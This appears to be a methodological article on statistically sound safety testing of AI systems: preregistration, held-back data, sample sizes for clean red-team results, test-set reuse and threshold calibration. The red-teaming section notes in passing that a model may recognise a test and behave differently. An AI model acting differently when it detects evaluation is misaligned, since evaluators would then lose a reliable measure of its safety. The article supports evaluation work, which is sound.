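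Many AI researchers keep the plan themselves, usually in a version-controlled repository, which stores successive versions of files. In the physics study, the researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts in such a file before producing any data. If they later found a real flaw, they did not edit that file. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which any undeclared departure from the plan voids the test. In one series, the run started 18 seconds after the researchers committed the rules, and its log recorded which version of the rules it had used. For an earlier series, though, they drafted the rules while the run was under way, before reading any of its output.

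A record like this helps an honest team keep track of what it decided, but it is weaker evidence for a sceptical outsider, because whoever controls a repository can rewrite its history and alter the dates. The developer of a safety-critical system should therefore give a copy of the plan to someone else before the test. *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, lets the developer share the plan with a trusted third party, a review board or the public, depending on how sensitive it is. If even the third party must not read the plan, the developer can deposit a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file, which changes if even one character of the file is altered.

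The developer should not hold the unopened data either. An independent firm could employ the attendants who follow the robot and keep their scores until the last run. Someone also has to watch the results for danger as they come in, and the firm can do this and apply the stopping rule without telling the developer how the test is going. If the data already exist, as with a hospital's stored scans, the hospital can run the software and return only the final result. The developer then never sees the scans, so they can be used in later tests, although each reuse reveals a little about them.

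For tests of general-purpose models, the equivalent is a set of tasks that the people tuning the system never see. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes using one set of tasks to draw out a model's abilities and another to measure them, because using the same tasks for both can overstate what the model can do.

### Evidence that registration changes results

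The evidence on preregistration comes mostly from medicine and psychology. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, none was registered in advance and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only two (8%) found such a benefit.

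Twelve of the 25 later trials did show significant benefits on other heart-related outcomes. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in almost half of the trials, close to the earlier 57%. A developer has the same freedom when choosing which districts to report.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. They found no sign that tougher comparisons explained it, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care improved over those years, which left less room for new treatments to help. Every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around then. Their table shows that 18 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the register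 opened. So most of these trials must have been registered after work had begun, which is weaker than registering beforehand.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites a similar gap in psychology. 96% of standard articles reported a positive result for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept based on their plan before the results exist. Some of this gap may come from researchers choosing Registered Reports for riskier ideas. Both comparisons suggest that choosing freely after seeing the results can greatly inflate success rates, but neither gives a figure that a reviewer could use to correct an AI developer's results.

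Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing guidelines that require authors to report their planned outcomes and declare any changes. The trials correctly reported only 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial.

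Goldacre and colleagues found that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each one. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every letter. Some editors seemed not to realise that authors may change an outcome as long as they say so. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours. Goldacre and colleagues counted departures from the plans but did not measure how much each one changed a trial's conclusion, so the 87% is not a rate of false findings. A regulator that accepts registered plans for AI systems should still budget for this checking and do it before approval, when the developer has a strong reason to answer.

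Preregistration is newer in AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators commit publicly to their thresholds and decision rules before a run, and record the performance they expect. The AI Security Institute described a longer-term goal of defining in advance which results would put a model above a dangerous level of capability. These are proposals and aims, but the two 2026 studies that locked their plans in repositories show that preregistration is workable for small research teams. The studies do not show how often it changes a developer's conclusions.

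### Delay and private looks

In response to the objection that registration slows development, Carro and colleagues accept that it moves work to the start of a project. But they argue that planning can reveal, before anyone pays to collect data, that a test will have too little to support its analysis. They also report that the AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations. They would not use their protocol for pure exploration, for routine evaluations with settled methods, or where time is very short.

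The exception for short deadlines is awkward because a company has a strong incentive to report a good result in the weeks before a launch. A plan as short as the robot company's would take perhaps a day to write. Collecting the 2,000 runs takes eight weeks, but the company needs them for a sound test whether or not it registers. Freezing the software for that long is hard for a company that updates every week. A sequential test, which lets the company examine results as they arrive, can sometimes shorten the wait.

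A more serious objection is that a developer can run the test privately, adjust the envelope until the system passes, and then register the plan as if the test had not been run. This would be expensive with a delivery robot, and the attendants would know about it. With a language model, a developer can run a whole evaluation overnight and delete the results. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt the value of registration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary because cost no longer discourages people from searching until something works. That is a good reason to want a safeguard, but registration doesn't stop a developer from running the test first.

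Vaccaro proposes requiring a history of earlier tests and a signed statement that data collection has not begun. A dishonest developer can lie about both, but would then leave a false record for others to find. Carro and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the plan before the test. If a reviewer asks for even a small change, such as a different sample of streets, the developer can't satisfy the request with results that already exist.

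Thomas and colleagues propose a safeguard that does not depend on researchers' honesty. They note that preregistration protects a study only if the data do not exist yet, and researchers can generate the data from a public model at any time. Under their protocol, researchers register the full analysis and the rules for which future models are eligible, then run the analysis on the first eligible model to be released. They cannot have tuned the analysis to that model because it was not yet available when they registered.

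They tested this on two questions where they knew there was no real effect. One asked models to spot AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. The other asked which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. They tried 11 versions of the analysis on 20 models and looked for versions that produced a false effect. When they reran those versions on the next model, the false effect disappeared in 73.9% of cases on the first question and 72.7% on the second. They also registered the experiment in March 2026. Of the seven versions that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on the next model released.

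More than a quarter of the false effects therefore survived in the main comparison, and seven cases are too few to establish a better rate. The threshold for counting a false effect was also low. On the food diaries, a version counted if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would reach that about 31% of the time, so many of these effects could disappear on the next model by chance alone.

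A developer can use only part of this protocol in a safety case, because a safety case concerns one version of a system and the developer can't test the envelope on the next version and apply the result to this one. The developer can instead use inputs that did not exist when it registered the plan. The robot company can register in March and count only orders that customers place from April. The developer of a chatbot can use later conversations, or questions that an outside group writes after registration. A developer that privately looked at older data could still use it to choose a flattering envelope, but could not learn from it how the new runs would turn out.

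## Testing the fixed envelope on held-back data

Once a developer has fixed the envelope and registered a plan, the test itself is fairly simple. Someone runs the system inside the envelope on data that nobody used to choose it, counts the failures, and works out how high the true failure rate could still be. The full procedure, starting before the developer has chosen the envelope, is:

1. Set some data aside before anyone looks at the results, or budget for new runs.
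2. Choose the envelope from the remaining data, by any method.
3. Freeze the envelope, the software, the definition of a failure and the pass mark.
4. Draw test cases from inside the envelope in the proportions that real use will produce.
5. Count every failure that meets the registered definition.
6. Compute the upper confidence bound from the number of failures and the number of runs.
7. Compare the bound with the pass mark, and do what the plan says.

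For step 6, if k of the n runs failed, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. It solves Σ C(n,i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k. Statistical software lists this as the exact or Clopper-Pearson bound.

In the robot company's five districts of the uniform city, 500 fresh runs should produce about 25 failures, compared with the 12 used to calculate its earlier upper bound of 3.9% on the failure rate. With 25 failures, the bound rises to about 6.9%, so the earlier claim does not hold.

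Twenty-five failures do not prove that the true rate is above 3.9%, since a robot with a rate of exactly 3.9% would have 25 or more failures in 500 runs about one time in eight. But the company has to show that its robot is safe, and it can no longer use the 3.9% figure to do so. A test of this size could also easily fail to support a claim that is true. To support a bound of 3.9%, the company needs to see 12 or fewer failures again, and it would have only about a 58% chance of that if the true rate were 2.4%, as the first results suggested. It should work out such chances before it settles the number of runs.

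### Splitting old data or collecting new data

A company that can't afford new runs can split the ones it has, provided nobody has seen the results yet. Suppose the robot company had randomly set aside 50 of the 100 runs from each district, and kept a district in the envelope if the other 50 runs had at most one failure. In the uniform city, it would keep five or six districts. The held-back runs from those districts would fail about 5% of the time, which is the true rate, because they weren't used to choose the districts.

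Splitting the data leaves fewer results for choosing districts, so the choice is less reliable. In the divided city, where half the districts have a 1% failure rate and half have 9%, the chance that at least one bad district is included in the envelope rises from about 17% to about 42%. Splitting also doesn't help a company that has already looked at all 2,000 results, because it has no unseen runs to set aside.

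A random split also draws both halves from the same streets in the same weeks, so testing on the held-back half can show that the company was lucky but not that its streets or weeks were unusual. To find out whether an envelope will work next season, the company should choose it on earlier runs and test it on later ones. To find out whether it will work in a new city, the company has to hold back whole cities. Testing on held-back cities works only if the envelope is a rule, such as a maximum kerb height, because a list of named districts can't be applied to another city.

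When a claim is about new sites, the number of sites tested matters more than the number of runs. *Machine Learning Automation Toolbox (MLaut)* (2019) states that the reliability of a guarantee for an unseen hospital depends mainly on the number of hospitals tested, not the number of patients. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

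Three sites can reveal a gross problem, but they are weak evidence about other sites. If a maker picks three hospitals at random and the device works well in all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of hospitals where it works badly is still 63%. The device would have to work well in 29 out of 29 randomly chosen hospitals to bring that bound below 10%.

Collecting new data costs more than splitting an existing dataset, but new data reflect any changes since the first test, and nobody could have seen them before the envelope was fixed. Old data are most useful for situations too rare to wait for, such as an uncommon disease with past cases in a hospital's archive.

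### How many runs a clean test needs

The shortest test that can support a given claim is one without any failures. If the true failure rate is p, each run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants this probability to be no more than α, the accepted risk of passing a system whose failure rate is p. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln α. Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

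n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the developer needs 299 runs. For small p, the formula is close to 3/p, so a failure ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to rule out. The table applies the formula to the delivery robot, which makes 250 test runs a week.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failures | Time for the delivery robot |
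|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | just over a week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | more than 2 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 23 years |

The last two rows are out of reach for a single robot, and developers of driverless cars face the same arithmetic in miles.

A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it often rejects good systems. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the claim, would still fail at least once in 299 runs about a quarter of the time. The company can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows some failures. Allowing up to one failure in 473 runs, or three in 773, also gives a bound just under 1%, and the same robot would pass these tests about 92% and 99% of the time, respectively. The company has to choose one plan before testing. It may also want to allow some blocked pavements but no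 injuries.

### Clean results in red-team tests

The formula also applies to language models. In a red-team test, people or programs try to get a model to produce harmful output, and developers often cite a test that produces none as evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strong this evidence is for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to these prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would produce this result 59% of the time.

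Kaur also asked how strongly a clean result should favor one possible rate over another twice as high. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate, but only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. When both rates are below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean prompts would shift the odds by less than a factor of two. Kaur concludes that current test sets are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones, for which developers need other kinds of evidence.

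These results depend on the trials being approximately independent and the scoring rule staying fixed. A stricter rule counts more answers as harmful, which changes the measured rate. Kaur also assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, because published estimates are sparse. The assumed rates don't affect the sample sizes, but they do affect whether a test set counts as large enough for a particular harm.

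Skilled attackers adapt each attempt to the model's last answer instead of sending a fixed list of prompts, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. One campaign can still provide strong evidence. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Kaur estimates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a rate of one in 1,000.

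The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, a developer would have to run the same kind of campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Even then, the estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the test and behaves differently.

### Related runs and leaks between the sets

Drawing orders at random, as in the robot's registered plan, keeps the runs roughly independent. Suppose the company instead saves money by picking 80 routes and driving each 25 times. Runs on the same route share kerbs and crossings, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the 25th run adds less information than the first.

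Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per route and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same route. If m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 2,000 runs give about as much information as 590 independent ones. With 29 failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from just under 2% to roughly 2.5%, so a robot that seemed to pass now fails. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends computing the final bound with a statistical model of the clusters.

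The unit of analysis can also be unclear in a published result. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which answered 328 held-out prompts five times each. For four of the prompts, scorers judged at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a bad answer. But users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer because the report doesn't give the number of bad answers.

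Leakage is a different problem, in which information about the held-back data reaches the people or software choosing the envelope. It can happen even if nobody opens the held-back files. If the company tunes its kerb limit on a street on Monday and tests it on the same street on Tuesday, the test reuses the kerbs that helped set the limit. Prompts made from templates cause the same problem if variants of one template appear in both the tuning and held-back sets, so the developer should keep all variants of a template in the same set.

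A quirk shared by both sets can do similar damage even when no case appears in both. In an example from the FDA's draft guidance, clinical photographs show a ruler beside the melanomas. A model may learn to recognise the ruler, and if the test photographs contain rulers too, its predictions will look correct. Photographs from a clinic that doesn't use rulers would expose the error, which is one reason to test at new sites.

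### Gaps that a good average can hide

A robot can pass the registered test of at most 29 failures in 2,000 runs and still be dangerous in part of its envelope. Suppose it fails on 0.5% of deliveries in nine of its ten districts and on 8%, or about one in 12, in the tenth. If all ten districts have equal demand, its average failure rate is 1.25%, and it passes the test about four times in five.

The plan should therefore also set a limit for each district, or at least state that each district's results will be reported separately. In 2022 guidance on software that marks suspected abnormalities in medical scans, the FDA asks for enough cases in each important group to give an estimate with a confidence interval. It asks for enough to prove a claim about a group only if the maker wants to make that claim. Proving a separate limit for each district takes many runs. With 200 runs in a district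 and no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 1.5%.

The edge of the envelope usually has even fewer cases. Suppose only 20 of the 2,000 runs meet a kerb between 8 and 10 cm high, just under the limit. A robot that fails on 10% of such kerbs has about a 12% chance of getting over all 20, and even if it does, the upper bound on its failure rate there is 14%. The company should plan extra runs on high kerbs and report them separately, since adding them to the main sample would make that sample unlike real use.

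Similarly, for scans, the FDA guidance lets a maker add cases known to challenge doctors, as long as they fall within the intended use and were not chosen based on how well the device performed on them. The maker may report results on these cases alongside results from consecutive patients at each site.

Even a large test gives the wrong average if its mix of cases differs from real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates this with a program that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94% accuracy, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the figure would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated the German figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real proportions. The robot company could do the same if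 its attendants prefer to work in daylight, but weighting can't help with conditions the company never tested.

A test with no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in service unless something links the test cases to real use, because the failures could be concentrated in cases that the test almost never includes. Kaur compared the prompts in two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They can still be useful, because real attacks may also look unlike ordinary queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

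### After a failed validation

When the robot company's five districts fail the new test, the company will be tempted to drop the two worst districts and keep the rest. The three remaining districts would show about 3.8% failures on average, although the true rate there is still 5%. Using the 500 new runs to redraw the envelope would turn them from validation data into selection data, so they couldn't support the new envelope any better than the first 2,000 runs supported the old one.

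The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) applies the same rule to models: once information from a test set has reached the modeller, the set can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense. *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits* (2021) likewise recommends using a test set only once and testing a retuned method on additional unseen data, though it acknowledges that such data can be scarce. The terms can be confusing because machine-learning researchers often call the data they use to tune a model a "validation set", whereas in a safety case it would be selection data.

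The company can still combine the runs from a failed test with the original 2,000 to look for causes of the failure and choose a better envelope for the next registered test. If the test failed only because it was too short, the company can't keep adding runs until it passes, unless it originally planned a sequential test.

Testing every attempt on fresh data quickly increases the number of cases needed. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a cautious formula for the total. A developer needs T ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²) cases to estimate the true error rates of T successive models to within ε, with an overall risk δ that any estimate is further off. For a margin of one percentage point and a 5% risk, this is about 18,400 cases for one model and about 300,000 for ten. The total rises more than tenfold because each of the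 ten estimates also has to be more certain.

### Reusing the held-back set

Given these costs, developers often test new versions on the same held-back set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this can overstate accuracy. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-back records, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no program could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept only the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the same held-back records.

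Developers of medical AI have a strong incentive to reuse test data because good scans with a confirmed diagnosis are hard to get. In *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) simulated developers who repeatedly updated a program and tested it on the same cases. The programs overfit those cases even when the developers saw only one overall score after each test. Similarly, a company testing an envelope still leaks information about the held-back data if it hides the individual runs from its engineers but tells them the overall failure rate.

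Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021) studied the problem further in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*. They retrained five types of algorithm over many rounds and tested them on the same fairly small set each time. They scored each algorithm by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. According to the summary in the FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, the measured AUC became substantially higher than the true one.

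Both studies also tried Thresholdout, a reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues had proposed as a remedy. The developer never sees the held-back data directly. It submits a question, such as the failure rate of a new version, and a program compares the answer on the developer's own data with the answer on the held-back data. If the two are close, the program returns the developer's own figure, which reveals only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-back figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

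In Dwork and colleagues' experiment, this prevented the overfitting. It also substantially reduced the bias in Gossmann and colleagues' simulations, though the reported scores became somewhat less certain. The mathematical guarantee is harder to use. It assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population and, taken literally, would require more than 100 million held-back cases to answer even ten questions to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct application, and their own experiment used looser ones.

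An error of one percentage point is also a problem for a safety case, because it is half the 2% failure rate the robot company wants to rule out. Thresholdout is therefore better suited to guiding development than to the final test.

A simpler way to limit the leak is to release only "pass" or "fail". Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) analysed this for updates to medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Since each answer can influence the next update, ten tests could involve any of 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, different updates. If a developer divides its 5% error allowance equally among all of them, each test needs 988 clean runs to rule out a 1% failure rate, instead of the 299 needed for a single test. A developer who stops at the first pass needs only 528, because every earlier result must have been a fail, which leaves ten possible updates. The same calculation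 works for redrawn envelopes, as long as each one contains that many held-back runs. Feng and colleagues found that equal division is often too strict, and developed methods that approved more good updates while still controlling the error rate.

Some evidence suggests that reusing held-back data does little harm in practice. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used to test models for years. Models generally did worse on the new images, but the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, and there was little or no sign that repeated testing had caused the drop. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than 100 competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

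These findings are reassuring for someone who compares models on a large, fixed test set. They are much less reassuring for envelopes, because a developer who redraws an envelope after a failed test removes the images the model got wrong, while a competitor on a fixed test set can only change the model.

Some device makers can't get enough new data for each test. The FDA's 2022 guidance discourages reusing test data but lists controls for makers who want to try it. They should draw each test set at random from a larger database that keeps growing, retire outdated scans, and set a small fixed limit on how often they use any case. A firewall should keep the algorithm's developers from seeing anything but summary results, and a log should record every access. With the same aim, Raykar and Saha (2015), in *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models*, propose workflows for dividing newly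 collected data among the training, validation and test sets. The FDA also asks makers to report results separately for reused and new cases. If the device does clearly better on the reused cases, its developers have probably tuned it to them.

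## Correcting for the search when there is no fresh data

Some developers can't get new data. The maker of a device for a rare disease may already have used every confirmed case in its partner hospitals, and a company that wrecks a vehicle in each crash test can't afford several hundred more tests. These developers have only the results they used to choose the envelope. They can still calculate a valid upper bound from those results if they raise it enough to allow for every other envelope they could have chosen.

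To correct for the search, a developer has to know which envelopes were candidates. These include envelopes that nobody calculated a figure for but that the developer would have picked if the results had been different. If nobody can reconstruct the list of candidates, the methods below don't work.

### Dividing the error allowance

Suppose a developer has K candidate envelopes and accepts a 5% risk, α, of approving one whose true failure rate is above 1%. The simplest correction is to divide that risk equally and test each candidate with an allowance of α/K. Each unsafe candidate then has at most an α/K chance of passing. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound, so:

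P(any unsafe candidate passes) ≤ K × α/K = α

The Bonferroni correction is valid even if the candidate envelopes overlap, and the developer may choose any candidate that passes, for any reason.

If the chosen envelope had no failures, the formula for a clean test still applies, with α/K in place of α:

n ≥ ln(α/K) / ln(1 − p)

For 20 candidates and a claimed failure rate of 1%, α/K is 0.0025 and the formula gives 596.1, so the developer needs 597 runs without a failure inside the envelope it chooses. The last column of the table shows how often an envelope with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the claimed rate, would pass this test.

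| Candidate envelopes | Clean runs needed inside the chosen one | Chance that a 0.1% envelope passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 74% |
| 20 | 597 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 986 | 37% |
| 1,048,575 (every combination of 20 conditions) | 1,678 | 19% |

The required number of runs grows slowly with the number of candidates because each extra run multiplies an unsafe envelope's chance of a clean record by 0.99 or less. Another 69 runs at least halve that chance, which offsets doubling the number of candidates. But requiring more runs without a failure also rejects more good envelopes, as the last column shows.

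A fresh test of the chosen envelope takes 299 clean runs, however many candidates there were. Correcting for 20 candidates takes 298 more runs than testing one, so with 20 candidates both approaches add about the same number of runs. With a longer list, a developer who can still make new runs is usually better off running a fresh test.

The correction also works when there are failures. In the uniform city, the robot company's upper bound was 3.9%, but it could have kept any combination of its 20 districts. If it divides the 5% allowance among all 1,048,575 combinations, the bound rises to about 8.2%, which is above the true rate of 5%. In the divided city, the ten good districts had about ten failures in 1,000 runs. There the bound rises from 1.7% to about 3.8%, although the true rate is only 1.14%. Luck played almost no part in that choice, but the full correction still applies because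 the union bound ignores how much the districts really differ.

A company that expects one envelope to win can reduce the number of clean runs that envelope needs by dividing the allowance unequally before it sees any results. If it gives half to the favourite and splits the rest equally among 19 others, the favourite needs 368 clean runs and each of the others needs 661.

Leaving candidates off the list makes the bound invalid. Suppose a company declares 20 candidates and reports 597 clean runs, but it searched 1,000, each with its own 597 runs and a true failure rate of 1%. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 had a clean record is about 92%. A developer who kept no list can correct for a larger set, as long as it contains everything the developer might have chosen, such as all combinations of the 20 conditions it recorded. That set is still too small if the developer also decided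 after seeing the results to count dusk as night, or to stop counting a certain kind of failure.

### Testing nested envelopes in a fixed order

A developer can avoid dividing the allowance if its candidates fit inside one another, as they do when the only question is how high a kerb the robot may attempt. It can use fixed-sequence testing:

1. Before looking at the results, list the envelopes from narrowest to widest.
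2. Calculate the ordinary 95% upper bound for the narrowest one, using all the runs inside it.
3. If the bound is below the target, test the next envelope in the same way, again with the full 5% allowance.
4. Stop at the first envelope that fails, and permit the last one that passed.

Suppose the robot company wants a failure rate below 2% and has these results:

| Highest kerb allowed | Runs | Failures | 95% upper bound | Result |
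|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 400 | 2 | 1.6% | pass |
| 6 cm | 700 | 5 | 1.5% | pass |
| 8 cm | 1,000 | 10 | 1.7% | pass |
| 10 cm | 1,200 | 17 | 2.1% | fail, so stop |
| 12 cm | 1,500 | 20 | 1.9% | not tested |

The company may permit kerbs up to 8 cm. It can't use the 12 cm limit, even though the bound for that limit is below 2%, because the test included no kerbs higher than 10 cm.

The company can run all five tests at the full 5% and still have at most a 5% chance of approving any unsafe envelope, because it stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe envelope only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the company could skip a failed envelope and carry on, every later unsafe envelope would get its own chance to pass.

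The developer can test the envelopes in any order fixed beforehand, but a poor order wastes the data. Suppose it starts with the narrowest envelope, which has only 100 runs. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, which is too high to support a 2% claim, so testing stops and the developer can permit nothing. It should start with an envelope that has at least 149 runs, the fewest that can support a 2% claim if none fail. It can also start at several points on the list and divide the 5% error allowance among them, so that one unlucky result near the beginning doesn't stop all testing.

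### Confidence thresholds

Many AI systems have an envelope that depends on their confidence scores. For example, a program that reads scans may pass a case to a doctor whenever its score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold adds cases to the envelope without removing any, so the possible envelopes are nested, and there may be hundreds of them.

A common rule sets the threshold at the most permissive value for which the observed error rate is within the target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses this rule to decide when a language model should decline to answer. The rule leaves no margin for chance, and it picks the threshold most likely to have met the target by luck.

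Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. The developer lists the thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that the system's error rate on the cases it answers is above the target. The P-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the error rate were exactly at the target, so a P-value below 5% is equivalent to a 95% upper bound below the target. The developer then applies the union-bound correction or fixed-sequence testing to the P-values to get a list of approved thresholds. It can choose any threshold on the list, even by looking at the same data again, because the 5% limit on the chance of a wrong approval covers the whole list.

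Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, with 5,000 images for setting the threshold and 1,001 candidate thresholds. The union bound divides the allowance by 1,001, which is wasteful because neighbouring thresholds admit almost the same images and are hardly separate chances to get lucky. Fixed-sequence testing did much better across their experiments. They also describe a more general scheme in which each candidate starts with a share of the allowance and hands it on to its neighbours if it passes. This suits envelopes with two or more limits, such as kerb height and rainfall, because the candidates have no single natural order.

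Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how much the correction can matter. They used language models to judge which of two summaries was better, and wanted the models to agree with people on at least 90% of the pairs they judged. They set the thresholds on 500 examples, checked the result on others, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. When they set the thresholds using the observed error rate alone, the judge met the target in 47.5% of repetitions with GPT-4-turbo, 54.7% with Mistral-7B and 79% with GPT-3.5-turbo. With fixed-sequence testing, which guarantees meeting the target in at least 90% of repetitions, they met it in 90.8%.

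The corrected system judged 55.7% of the pairs, slightly fewer than the 57.7% that GPT-4-turbo judged without correction. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the corrected system also passed difficult pairs from cheaper models to stronger ones. Still, the result shows that a valid threshold doesn't have to shrink the envelope much.

Since 2022, other researchers have looked for less cautious rules. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found an exact counterexample to one of them, which takes the most permissive threshold that looks safe after adding a small margin. With 25 calibration cases and a target of 20%, the rule's error rate on accepted answers is 20.8%, so it does not guarantee its target. Their alternative starts from a threshold already shown to be safe on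 separate data and loosens it by a limited number of steps.

Even so, Learn then Test let the models answer more questions than Wang and colleagues' best method in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee is also more useful in a safety case because it limits the chance that the threshold a developer deploys is unsafe. Wang and colleagues control the error rate averaged over many repetitions of the calibration, so some of the resulting thresholds may be unsafe.

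*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) surveys extensions of the method. They let a developer set a limit on a quantile instead of an average, for example by requiring 95% of responses to arrive within a given delay. A developer can also require a threshold to meet several requirements at once, or combine a few human-scored cases with many scored by another AI system. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) describes a version that tests candidates in rounds and drops the weak ones early, which saves runs when each is expensive.

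All of these extensions take the list of candidates as given. A developer may use any tuning method to draw up the list, provided it doesn't use the calibration data. If the developer tries 1,000 settings on the calibration data and submits the best 20, all 1,000 count as candidates.

### Correcting a discovered subgroup by resampling

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they search a finished trial for a group of patients whom the treatment harms. That group's result is extreme partly by luck, and nobody is likely to run the trial again. Two papers from 2026 develop a correction that uses the trial's own data to estimate how much the search exaggerated the result.

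The method appears in León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*. It works as follows:

1. List every candidate subgroup. Each combines at most two cut-offs, such as "severe tumour and low progesterone receptor".
2. Estimate the treatment's effect in each subgroup, and how much each patient influences that estimate.
3. Give every patient a random weight, use the same weights for all the subgroups, and work out how each estimate changes.
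4. Apply the original selection rule to the changed estimates, and record which subgroup wins and how much the weights helped it.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. The average help that the winners received is an estimate of how much luck helped the original winner, so subtract it.
6. Use the variation between repetitions to calculate an interval around the corrected estimate.

The robot company could do the same with its 2,000 runs by repeatedly reweighting them, choosing again each time which districts to drop, and measuring how much each new selection inflated the result. The calculation is fast. On data from a breast cancer trial, 5,000 repetitions took less than half a second, whereas 1,000 repetitions of the full search took one to ten minutes.

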